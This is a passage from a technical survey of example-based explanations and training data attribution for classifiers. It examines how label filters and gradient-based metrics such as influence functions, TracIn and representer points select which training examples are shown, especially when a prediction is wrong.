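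With a label filter, consistency is always 1. Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ receive the same example, and its training label is $y$. The filter admits the example for both inputs only if $\hat{c}(x) = y$ and $\hat{c}(x') = y$, so the two predictions must be equal. This result doesn't depend on the distance, the quality of the model or the distribution of inputs, so it holds for pixel distance and for a random draw. The player in the guessing game can read the prediction from the example's label, so displaying the predicted label without an example would achieve the same score.

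Filtering by the model's prediction instead of the training label has the same effect, because the retrieved example's prediction replaces $y$. The player would then need to know that prediction, since the example's training label might differ from it.

Sufficiency is harder to satisfy, and testing it requires a definition of when a training example applies to an input. Dasgupta and colleagues offer two. Under the first, an example applies to the inputs for which it is the nearest neighbour. In the six-example case from the previous section, the query's nearest neighbour is b1, but the filter removes b1 and shows a1. Under this definition, a1 does not apply to the query it is supposed to explain.

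We can't repair this by saying that a1 applies to every input for which the filtered search would return it. Sufficiency would then equal consistency and always be 1, but this would break Dasgupta and colleagues' requirement that whether an explanation applies depend only on the input, not on its true or predicted label.

Their second option is that an example applies to every input within some distance $\tau$ of it. For a1 to apply to the query, $\tau$ must be more than 1.3, the distance between them. Suppose $\tau$ is 1.5 and the model predicts A for 60% of the inputs within this distance of a1 and B for the rest. The local sufficiency is then 0.6. A reader who sees only a1 and its label can't tell this, because the filter would show an A whatever the local sufficiency was. A query close to another class may also need a larger $\tau$ to reach an example of the predicted class, and a larger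 region is more likely to include inputs with other predictions.

Sufficiency is therefore the more useful measure for a filtered explanation, and a developer could print it beside the example. It takes more work to calculate because it requires a sample of realistic inputs, and a sample from one hospital may give the wrong figure for another. It also measures only whether the model gives nearby inputs the same label, so a network that misclassifies a whole group of unusual sixes as zeros could have a sufficiency of 1 for that group.

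### Justification and persuasion

The class test gives the same score to an example chosen with the classifier's embedding and one chosen with an unrelated measure of similarity. Liu and colleagues separate justification from persuasion by which measure was used, and they count an example chosen with a second model's similarity measure as persuasion.

By this standard, choosing the nearest example by pixel distance among those with the predicted label is also persuasion. Unlike the class test, the randomization test with the predicted label held fixed would detect rankings based on pixel distance or a second model, because those rankings don't change when we replace the classifier.

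Liu and colleagues try to make the classifier's own examples look more like the query, so that no second model is necessary. They ask people which of two images is closer to a reference image, then train one network both to classify correctly and to reproduce these judgments, weighting both goals equally. They first tried this on drawings of two fictional insects, with a simulated person who compared the drawings by four visible features. The new network and a standard one both classified every drawing correctly. When each supplied an example of the predicted class, the simulated person found the new network's example closer to the query in 81% to 92% of comparisons, depending on which features the person attended to. An explanation can therefore become more plausible without a second model, at least in a task this simple.

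Liu and colleagues also call a display "persuasive" when it pairs the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other class. They expect it to cause over-reliance and say it may be unethical in practice, so they use it only to evaluate representations. In the insect experiment, the simulated person answered correctly every time with this display and the new network, but the network made no errors that could have misled anyone.

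In this second kind of persuasion, both examples come from the classifier's own embedding. The display is persuasive because the choice of examples is one-sided. A label filter is also one-sided, since it leaves out the other class, yet Liu and colleagues count it as justification when the ranking comes from the classifier.

### The tests in later work

Research on data attribution, which scores training examples by their contribution to a model's output, also uses the class test. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models and compares the top-ranked examples with the test example's own label instead of the predicted one. This version no longer rewards wrong-class examples when the model errs, but a method can score well by finding examples with the correct label even when the model predicted a different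 one.

Their main test, the linear datamodeling score, does not use labels in this way. It measures how well attribution scores predict the order of the results when models are trained on different subsets of the data. Even on this test, a method can ignore the model and still score well. On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, a general-purpose text embedding unconnected to the fine-tuned model scored 26.80, while the best gradient-based method scored 26.82. The same embedding scored below 2 on the other three datasets. Text similarity may have been enough to predict the results where the data split into two broad groups, so a good score on one dataset is weak evidence that a method reflects the model.

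A result from the same year makes the randomization test harder to interpret. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied four attribution methods to models with random parameters. One of them, TRAK, which works with compressed gradients, still did better than chance at predicting the effects of retraining and at finding the 10% of labels that had been flipped in a set of 1,000 examples. Rankings from a trained and an untrained model may therefore correlate because both reflect real structure in the data. A low correlation shows that training changed the ranking, but not that it improved it.

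*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) gives the class test a larger role and describes it as a simple sanity check. It averages the share of the top five examples that have the predicted label, using 2,000 test images from each of three datasets. Its method, DualDA, got a perfect score on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. Most of the eight competing methods scored below 0.2.

DualDA's formula largely guarantees this result. The method replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights are a sum over training examples. The score of training example $i$ for class $c$ is

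$$\tau_c(x, i) = \lambda_{ic}\; h(x_i)^\top h(x),$$

where $h$ is the embedding. The coefficient $\lambda_{ic}$ is never negative for examples labelled $c$ and never positive for the others. In many image networks, the coordinates of the embedding are never negative either, so neither is the product $h(x_i)^\top h(x)$. An example from another class then cannot have a positive score. As long as five examples of the predicted class do, they fill the top five places, much as they would with a label filter.

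The scores of the other methods depend on how researchers implement them. Gradient cosine scored 0.996 for Hanawa and colleagues, but Yolcu and colleagues report scores below 0.2 for all but three competitors, and gradient cosine is not one of the three. The two experiments used different data and networks. Yolcu and colleagues also compressed the gradients to 128 random projections to save computation, which may have discarded much of the information about class.

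The experiments also show that the class test is a poor guide to a method's other abilities. DualDA has a setting that controls how many training examples contribute to a prediction. It did best on the class test whatever the setting, but its subclass score on AwA2 ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. On MNIST, DualDA either failed completely or scored perfectly at detecting shortcuts, depending on the setting.

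For the shortcut test, Yolcu and colleagues add a small box or frame to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They then put the mark on images from other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. A method succeeds if it ranks the marked training images first. All these predictions are wrong, and the training images that explain them carry the predicted label rather than the true one. An engineer looking for the fault needs to see those images, which is a good argument for using the predicted label in the search. But any image of that class would pass the class test, whether or not it has the mark that caused the error.

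## How the label fed to a gradient-based method selects the class

Gradient cosine nearly always retrieves an example with the predicted label, even though it searches the whole training set. This happens because a gradient-based metric needs a label for the query, and training examples with that label tend to score highest. Replacing the predicted label of a misclassified query with the true one can therefore switch the retrieved examples from one class to the other without any change to the model.

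### Ranking examples by loss gradients

A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y$. Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for classes A, B and C. Its loss on the query is 0.60 if the label is A and 0.92 if the label is B.

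The gradient of the loss measures how quickly the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. A training step on an example moves the parameters against that example's gradient, which lowers the loss on that example and on any other input whose gradient points in a similar direction. Four metrics build on this. In the table, $g$ is the gradient for the query $x$ with label $y$, and $g'$ is the gradient for the training example $x'$ with its training label $y'$.

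| Metric | Score of the training example |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | $g \cdot g'$ |
| Gradient cosine | $g \cdot g' \,/\, (\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g' \rVert)$ |
| Influence functions | $g^\top H^{-1} g'$ |
| TracIn | $\sum_k \eta_k \; g_k \cdot g'_k$ |

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks. The score estimates how much the query's loss would rise if a training example were deleted. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the other training examples would limit the resulting change in the model's parameters.

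*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which estimates how much the training steps on an example lowered the loss on the query. It adds up gradient dot products at several saved stages of training, each weighted by the step size $\eta_k$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only some stages may make the estimate less accurate. When the data contain near-copies, Garima and colleagues prefer this approach to estimating the effect of removing an example, as Koh and Liang do, because removing one copy may change nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal.

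All four formulas take the training example's label from the dataset, but the developer has to choose another source for the query's label $y$.

### The residual derivation

Hanawa and colleagues show what the label does in logistic regression, the simplest model of this kind. The model computes a score $w_c \cdot x$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Its loss is

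$$\ell(x, y) = -\,w_y \cdot x + \log \sum_c \exp(w_c \cdot x).$$

Differentiating with respect to the weights of class $c$ gives

$$\nabla_{w_c} \ell(x, y) = (p_c - [c = y])\, x = r_c\, x,$$

where $[c = y]$ is 1 for the label's class and 0 for the others. The vector $r$ is the residual, which is the probability vector minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. To get the dot product of two gradients, we add up the products over all the classes:

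$$g \cdot g' = \sum_c (r_c\, x) \cdot (r'_c\, x') = (r \cdot r')(x \cdot x').$$

The length of each gradient is $\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert$, so dividing by both lengths leaves

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\, \cos(x, x').$$

The first factor compares the residuals and depends heavily on the labels, while the second compares only the inputs. The same formula holds for a deep network if we use only the gradients of its output layer and replace each input with its embedding. The formula is no longer exact with gradients from all layers, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine was also essential to gradient cosine's success in a convolutional network.

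A residual is zero or negative for the label's own class, because $p_y - 1 \le 0$, and zero or positive for every other class. If two examples have the same label, their residuals have matching signs in every position, so every product in $r \cdot r'$ is zero or positive and the residual cosine cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the products for the two labelled classes are zero or negative, and only the remaining classes can contribute positive products.

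### One query, two labels

For the earlier query, the model gives probabilities (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and predicts A, but suppose the true label is B. We compare the query with a typical A example, which has probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and residual (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), and a typical B example, which has probabilities (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) and residual (0.08, −0.10, 0.02).

| Label in the query's loss | Query's residual | Residual cosine with the A example | Residual cosine with the B example |
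|---|---|---|---|
| A (predicted) | (−0.45, 0.40, 0.05) | 0.996 | −0.958 |
| B (true) | (0.55, −0.60, 0.05) | −0.965 | 0.993 |

The model, the query and the two training examples are the same in both rows. The metric retrieves the A example with the predicted label and the B example with the true label. The model is nearly undecided between A and B, but this hardly affects the result, because the cosine does not depend on the residual's length, and the residual's direction depends mostly on the label.

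Similarity between the inputs can strengthen the contrast. Suppose the query is more similar to the B example (input cosine 0.90) than to the A example (0.60). Using the predicted label, the gradient cosine is about 0.60 for the A example and −0.86 for the B example. A less similar B example would score closer to zero. The B examples most similar to the query, which would be the most useful warning of an error, therefore rank at the very bottom.

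With only two classes, the residual cosine is exactly 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If the input cosines are positive, as they usually are for pixel values, gradient cosine ranks every example with the query's label above every example without it. Within the matching class, it ranks by input cosine, so the result is the same as filtering by label and then running an ordinary similarity search. With more classes the separation is less strict, but exceptions probably rarely reach the top, since gradient cosine scored 0.996 on the identical class test.

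The residual cosine does not help much in choosing among examples of the same class. When Hanawa and colleagues used it alone, its success rate on the identical subclass test was about chance, so the resemblance has to come from the rest of the gradient.

### Which label the original papers use

Koh and Liang define a training example's influence by its effect on the loss at a test point, which consists of an input and its recorded label. If the model misclassifies the test point, the loss is still computed with the true label, assuming the recorded label is correct. They call a training example helpful if removing it would increase that loss and harmful if removing it would reduce it.

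Garima and colleagues also use the loss on the test example, but call the two groups proponents and opponents. Their examples show that they use the true label, not the predicted one. For a misclassified automobile in CIFAR10, TracIn's proponents were similar automobiles. For a photograph of a microphone that a network classified as a band-aid, the top proponents were microphones of a different style. Garima and colleagues suggest that adding training images more like the test photograph might fix the error.

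*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) instead uses the predicted label in the loss, as Hanawa and colleagues do. A positive score then means removing the example would reduce the model's confidence in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) state in *DualView* that the class to explain can be either the correct class or the network's decision, and they use the decision in their experiments.

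| Label in the loss | "Helpful" examples for a misclassified query | "Harmful" examples for a misclassified query |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | support the wrong prediction | work against the wrong prediction |
| True | support the correct class | work against the correct class |

To find the cause of an error, a reader should therefore check the helpful list if the method uses the predicted label and the harmful list if it uses the true label. A reader who knows only that the examples are "helpful" could easily take examples that support a wrong prediction as evidence that the prediction is right.

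For a two-class model, changing the label reverses the entire ranking. If we write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, Koh and Liang's score for logistic regression, with positive values for helpful examples, is

$$y\,y' \; \sigma(-y\,\theta \cdot x)\; \sigma(-y'\,\theta \cdot x')\; x^\top H^{-1} x',$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which is always positive. Changing $y$ flips the sign of every training example's score and multiplies all the scores by the same positive factor. The most helpful example for the predicted label is then the most harmful one for the true label.

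The Hessian weakens the link between an example's label and the sign of its score. Koh and Liang trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and examined the scores for a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 was helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Including the Hessian made many of the 7s harmful. For the model, one of them was so different from the test image that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7. In another experiment, some of the most helpful images for a correctly classified image of a fish were of dogs. If such an image ranked first, it would fail the identical class test.

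### The sign rule for representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the query's loss altogether. They explain the score that the network gives to a class before it converts scores to probabilities. To do this, they retrain the output layer with a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on its weights $W$ until the gradient is zero. At that point,

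$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i r_i\, h(x_i)^\top + 2 \lambda W = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = -\frac{1}{2 \lambda n} \sum_i r_i\, h(x_i)^\top,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of training example $i$ and $h(x_i)$ is its embedding. Multiplying $W$ by the query's embedding splits the score for class $c$ into one contribution from each training example:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\; h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_{ic} = -\frac{r_{ic}}{2 \lambda n}.$$

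The signs of the residual make the coefficient $\alpha_{ic}$ positive if example $i$ has the training label $c$ and negative otherwise. As with DualDA, if embeddings have no negative coordinates, examples labelled $c$ can only raise the score for $c$, and all the others can only lower it. Yeh and colleagues call the first group excitatory and the second inhibitory.

The formula contains no label for the query, but the developer still has to choose which class's score to explain. The next table gives $2\lambda n$ times the coefficients for the A and B examples above and for a C example with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90).

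| Training label | Coefficient for A's score | Coefficient for B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| B | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The excitatory examples belong to the class we explain, whether that is the predicted class A or the true class B. Garima and colleagues observe that excitatory examples correspond to proponents when the prediction is correct and to opponents when it is wrong. This reversal is exact with two classes but not with three. The C example is inhibitory because it lowers the score for A, yet it is also an opponent for the true label B, since the dot product of its residual with the query's is −0.0075.

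When Yeh and colleagues examine antelope images that a network misclassified as deer, they look for training images that inhibit the antelope score. This analysis explains why the network missed the true class, so it requires knowing the true label.

Retraining on the recorded labels may produce a model that behaves differently from the one in use. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues therefore fit the new output layer to the network's own probabilities. The residual is then the new layer's probabilities minus the original network's. The penalty tends to make the new layer less confident, so this difference will usually be negative for the class the original network favours. The sign therefore depends on the model's prediction for the training example instead of the example's recorded label. An example labelled B that the model classifies as A, such as b2 in the earlier six-example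 case, would usually count as support for A.

### Why the same examples keep appearing

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so an example with a long gradient can outrank one whose gradient points in a direction much closer to the query's. In logistic regression, the gradient's length is $\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert$, so the longest gradients usually belong to examples that the model fits badly, which are often mislabelled or ambiguous.

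Suppose the training data include an outlier labelled C to which the model gives probabilities (0.05, 0.85, 0.10). Its residual is (0.05, 0.85, −0.90), about ten times as long as the A example's. We compare the two examples for our query with the predicted label A, assuming both inputs are equally similar to the query.

| Training example | Dot product of residuals | Cosine of residuals |
|---|---|---|
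| Typical A example | 0.078 | 0.996 |
| Outlier labelled C | 0.273 | 0.364 |

The dot product retrieves the outlier, which belongs to neither the predicted class nor the true class. It counts as support for A because training on it lowers the probability of B, the main alternative to A. It would score well for many other queries for the same reason. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of length, so it retrieves the A example.

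Hanawa and colleagues observed this effect on CIFAR10. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected only the few training examples with very long gradients, and often the same ones for queries of different classes. Replacing the dot product with cosine fixed most of the metrics. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, for example, the gradient metric's success on the class test rose from 0.30 to 0.99. But in a similar network on CIFAR10, influence functions improved only from 0.10 to 0.12, so gradient length cannot be the only cause of their failures.

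Garima and colleagues remove misclassified training examples from the displayed results because these are strong proponents or opponents for many different queries. This gives clearer patterns. For an encyclopedia article about a Spanish president, the remaining opponents were articles labelled "artist", two of them about people who had also been politicians. But the rule also removes examples like b2, which can warn of an error.

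Large gradients help find errors in the data. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR10's training labels and ranked the training examples by each one's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, while the first 20% of the other two methods' rankings contained fewer than half.

### Suppressing class outliers

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examines what is lost when a method suppresses these examples. It defines class outliers as training examples with high loss, which tend to share features with another class. Koh and Liang had found a clear case in a similar set of dog and fish photographs, where the image the model was least sure about contained both a dog and a fish.

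Nematov and colleagues compared influence functions, TracIn, datamodels and RelatIF. Datamodels train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate from the results how much each example matters. RelatIF modifies influence functions to penalise examples that affect the whole model. On the photographs, the examples that appeared in the most explanations usually had high loss, except under RelatIF. The researchers measured relevance as the average similarity between a query and its examples, and overlap as the share of examples that two explanations have in common.

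To measure correctness, they planted labelling rules, such as "all French messages are spam", in a set of text messages and checked that the model had learned the rules. For queries to which a rule applied, they counted how many of the retrieved examples the rule also applied to, including examples whose labels broke it. The scores for five-example explanations were as follows.

| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
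|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

RelatIF gave the most relevant and varied examples but recovered the planted rules least often. The messages that followed or broke a rule had high loss, so RelatIF's penalty excluded many of the examples that had taught the model the rule. This test favours methods that retrieve high-loss examples, because planting a rule creates them. Excluding such examples is still a problem for an ambiguous query, which may be best explained by an equally ambiguous training example.

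A newer remedy removes the loss from the score. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask how much more uncertain the model's output for the query would become without a given training example. They approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each output. For a single example, the score is

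$$\frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{v(x', x)^2}{v(x)\,\bigl(\nu - v(x')\bigr)}\right),$$

where $v(x', x)$ is the covariance between the outputs for the two inputs, $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are their variances, and $\nu$ is the assumed noise in the data. There is no residual in the formula, so a wrong label cannot inflate an example's score. Because the covariance is squared, however, the score cannot distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

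Tailor and colleagues also argue that RelatIF does not depend on labels when a model has a single output, because its normalisation cancels the residuals. However, the normalisation cancels only their size. It divides a residual $e$ by its absolute value, $\sqrt{e^2}$, which leaves $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label. The label therefore still decides which examples count as support, as it does with gradient cosine in the two-class case.

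The new score also needs a class when the network has several outputs. To test it, Tailor and colleagues put a small pattern on 1% of CIFAR10's training images and gave those images wrong labels, so the pattern caused misclassifications. They then searched for the altered images using the output for each query's ground-truth class. Their method found all the relevant images in its top 50, while the gradient dot product found 1%, no better than random selection. Cosine similarity between last-layer embeddings, which uses no label or class for the query, found 98.5%.

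## What is retrieved when the prediction is wrong

When the predicted label is wrong, a label filter carries the error into the explanation.

### The path of a misclassified query

Suppose a query's true label is B but the model predicts A. A filter by training label then keeps only the examples labelled A and discards every example labelled B, including any that are almost identical to the query. The search ranks the remaining examples by how close they are to the query, with the closest first.

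If all the training labels are correct, every example shown for a wrong prediction comes from the wrong class, and every example shown for a correct prediction comes from the right one. The share of explanations drawn wholly from a wrong class therefore equals the model's error rate,

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ examples come from a wrong class}) = \Pr(\hat{c}(x) \neq y) = 1 - a,$$

where $y$ is the query's true label and $a$ is the model's accuracy. The ranking method and the number of examples make no difference. *PCNN* reports an accuracy of 85.83% for a network tested on 5,794 photographs from CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. With a label filter, about 821 of those photographs would come with an explanation made up entirely of the wrong species.

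The overall error rate can hide large differences between classes. In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues, a network misclassified 15 of 181 antelope images, 12 of them as deer. About 8% of antelopes would therefore come with examples of another animal. A reader who sees the prediction "deer" needs to know the share of deer predictions that are wrong, which depends on how many images of real deer the model is given. If the 12 antelopes were the only animals wrongly labelled deer and the model also classified 12 real deer correctly, half the explanations for "deer" would show the wrong animal. With 1,200 real deer, the share would be about 1%.

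### Why the examples can look convincing

Retrieval ranks images by their resemblance to the query, so it selects the members of the wrong class that are easiest to confuse with the query. A close match is more likely in a large class. The five nearest images are the closest sixth of a CUB-200 species, which has about 30 training photographs, and the closest 0.1% of a CIFAR10 class, which has 5,000. If a frog is misclassified as a deer, a few of the 5,000 deer images may well look like it.

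The selected examples also tend to be unusual members of their class. Ford and Keane tested this with handwritten Kannada digits. They used the pixel-by-pixel median of each digit's training images as its prototype, then measured how far the retrieved examples were from the prototype of the predicted class. The average distance was 5.55 for nearest neighbours and 4.14 for examples chosen to be typical. The nearest neighbours were closer to the query, at 4.92 against 6.87. These averages combine 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions, so we can't tell from them whether the examples become even less typical after an error.

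If two classes look alike throughout, even typical members of the wrong class will be convincing. In an example from *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (*PCNN*), the network mistakes a photograph of an Elegant Tern for a Caspian Tern. Both are white seabirds with black caps, and the five nearest Caspian Terns look much like the bird in the photograph. In slides about the work, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues call such neighbours "deceptively convincing". The network gave Caspian Tern a probability of 64% and ranked the correct species second at 31%, but the same-label filter removed all photographs of Elegant Terns.

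When the model is wrong, it often still ranks the true class highly. *PCNN* reports that the true species was among the ten most probable for 98.63% of the CUB-200 photographs. If this figure and the 85.83% accuracy describe the same network, the true species was in the top ten for about 90% of the errors.

### Four causes of error

How much the examples reveal depends on why the model made the error. We can separate four causes, although one error may have several.

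Examples from look-alike classes resemble the query because the classes themselves are similar. *Responsibility* (2022) presents a method that inspects the training process to identify the training example most responsible for a prediction. The paper tests it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, where a simple model misclassified 70 of 600 test images. In the errors the paper shows, the most responsible training image looks similar to the query but belongs to another class. The method traced three shirts misclassified as pullovers to the same training image. A developer who compared the three errors could find that image and examine it, but someone looking at only one of the shirts would just see a similar garment.

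A model can also rely on a spurious cue, something that accompanies a class in the training data without defining it. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes a classifier that labels a jay as a little blue heron. Most training photographs of this heron show wetlands, so a label filter would probably return herons in wetlands. A reader might notice that the setting matches the jay's photograph better than the bird does, but could not tell from the photographs which one the model had used.

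Yamauchi and colleagues investigate this by shifting the query's embedding slightly towards a phrase and measuring how much the score for the predicted class, heron, rises. "Wetland habitat" raised the score most, while "bird in motion", which an earlier method had selected, slightly lowered it. This suggests that the background contributed to the error. However, the candidate phrases also depended on the predicted label. A language model wrote 100 of the 130 from the name of the predicted class alone, so a phrase typical of jays was unlikely to appear except among the other 30.

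Text classifiers pick up similar cues. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second said that a man's feet were off the ground. The model wrongly predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs shown in the paper were all labelled "contradiction" and all mentioned colours. The researchers suspected that the model associated colour words with contradiction, and scoring the importance of individual words supported this. Their search did not filter by label, but restricting it to the predicted label would have returned the same four pairs. The wrong-class examples exposed the cue here,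 at least to researchers who knew about the error and were looking for a pattern.

People who don't suspect a cue may miss it in the retrieved examples. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of one age group, so that a model learned to rely on it. Tagged images then became more common among the top-ranked training examples, but the tester had to know about the tag to choose the right X-rays to inspect. The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw influential training examples gave a median rating of 3 to both normal models and models that relied on an artificial cue, even when warned about such cues. The control group, which saw only predictions, gave the faulty models a median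 of 4. The examples seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

A label filter can hide a cue completely when the cue appears in training examples of the true class but not in the query. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A developer has to see the training photographs of sheep to find the cause, but a filter would show only ordinary cows because the network predicted "cow". A map of the important regions in the query did not help either, because it could not highlight a missing square.

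Mislabelled training data can mislead the reader. If annotators labelled some photographs of B as A, the model may learn to classify similar photographs as A, and a filter by training label then presents the mislabelled photographs as examples of A. They may be the most convincing examples, since they show the same kind of thing as the query. They are also the exception to the error-rate identity, because they belong to the query's true class despite their labels.

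The filter can also exclude training images whose labels contributed to the error. For all 12 antelopes that the network misclassified as deer, Yeh and colleagues found the same four training images among the strongest evidence against "antelope". These images contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant, so the network learned from them to lower its antelope score. A search limited to images labelled "deer" would exclude those labelled zebra and elephant.

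Rajani and colleagues planted wrong labels in 10% of 1,666 training pairs and used neighbours to find them. They flagged a pair if it was the nearest neighbour of a held-out input but its label differed from the model's prediction for that input. Of the flagged pairs, 84% had planted errors, and the flags covered 73% of the planted errors. To find as many by checking the pairs with the highest loss first, they would have had to go through about 65% of the training data. Requiring a neighbour's training label to match the prediction would rule out these mismatches, so the method would flag nothing.

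Finally, the query may be unlike anything in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest examples, however little they resemble the query. If we gave the bird classifier a photograph of a bat, it would predict one of its 200 species, and the filtered search would return five photographs of that species. In a milder case, a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar setting. Bacha and George mention a cow in a desert, which a model may classify as a camel if most of its training cows stood in grass. The filtered search would then return camels, probably in deserts.

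A reader may doubt the prediction if a very unusual query looks unlike the examples. To help the reader judge, a developer could show the query's distance from the examples beside the usual distance between neighbouring members of the predicted class. A short distance would not prove that the query is familiar, though, because a network can give an unfamiliar input an embedding close to those of familiar ones.

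### What a developer can learn from the wrong class

Wrong-class examples are useful to someone who already knows that the prediction is wrong, because they show what the model mistook the input for. Bacha and George describe a photograph of a sheep that a network classified as a dog. More photographs of sheep would tell the developer little, since the developer already knows the query shows a sheep. A training photograph of a dalmatian that resembles the sheep gives the developer a possible cause of the error to investigate.

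Their method, training feature attribution, finds such photographs and also identifies the parts of them that matter:

1. Score every training photograph $x'$ by its gradient cosine with the query, $S(x', x)$, using the query's true label in the loss.
2. Select the photographs with the lowest scores. A training step on one of these should increase the loss on the query, and they often carry the wrongly predicted label.
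3. Calculate how the score changes with each pixel of the selected photograph, $\nabla_{x'} S(x', x)$, and display the result as a map.

For the misclassified sheep, the two most harmful photographs were one of the dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second, the map highlighted the dog; the photograph alone would not have shown which animal mattered.

To test the maps, Bacha and George kept only the most important pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with average values and trained the network on the result for one step. Keeping the most important 20% of pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.08. This is good evidence that the maps find influential pixels. However, the experiment used the training images that were most helpful for randomly chosen test images, whereas diagnosing an error depends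 on harmful training images.

Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, diagnose errors by running the neighbours through the model. They retrieve neighbours without a label filter and sort them into five cases.

| Case | Neighbour's class, against the query's true class | Model's prediction for the neighbour | Suggested interpretation |
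|---|---|---|---|
| I | same | correct | the model fits well and the error is unexpected |
| II | same | wrong | the model may fit poorly |
| III | different | correct | the neighbour may have disrupted the prediction; if most neighbours are like this, the query is probably an outlier or near a boundary |
| IV | different | wrong, and different from the query's prediction | no clue |
| V | different | wrong, and the same as the query's prediction | the model treats the query like its neighbours, and the query may be an outlier in its own class |

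With a label filter, only Cases III and IV can occur. Every example carries the wrongly predicted label, which rules out Cases I and II. Case V is also impossible, because if the model gave a neighbour the same prediction as the query, that prediction would match the neighbour's training label and so be correct. A well-trained model classifies most of its training examples correctly, so nearly all the filtered examples would fall into Case III, whatever caused the query's error.

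Bilgin and Gunestas first applied the scheme to a dataset of 150 irises from three species. Their network classified a versicolor as a virginica. Of the 11 training flowers nearest to it, eight fell into Case III, two into Case I and one into Case IV. Bilgin and Gunestas concluded that the flower was probably an outlier or near a boundary, and a plot of petal measurements showed it close to the boundary between the two species. Filtering by training label would have removed the two versicolors, which ranked fifth and seventh, but left the three nearest flowers unchanged. The nearest flower was labeled virginica, so the filter would have presented it as support for the prediction, even though the network classified it as versicolor.

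Bilgin and Gunestas then trained a network on CIFAR10 that misclassified 3,139 of 10,000 test images. Almost half of these images' three nearest neighbours fell into Case III. They take this as a sign that the images were outliers or near class boundaries. This diagnosis is imprecise, because outliers and borderline images are different problems, and a neighbour can fall into Case III without belonging to the class that the model predicted.

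Examples can also guide the collection of new data. *RelatIF* describes an image that a model classified as a bird while also giving "plane" a high probability. Comparing the most relevant training examples for each label suggested that the image showed a plane. The paper proposes using such examples to decide what kind of training data would correct an error.

Examples drawn only from the class the model wrongly predicted leave part of the error unexplained, even for a developer. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) argues that a developer also wants to know why the model chose the wrong class over the correct one. Its method searches for changes to the image that would make the model predict the correct class, and found them for 1,831 of 2,121 misclassified images.

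### Reading the examples without the true label

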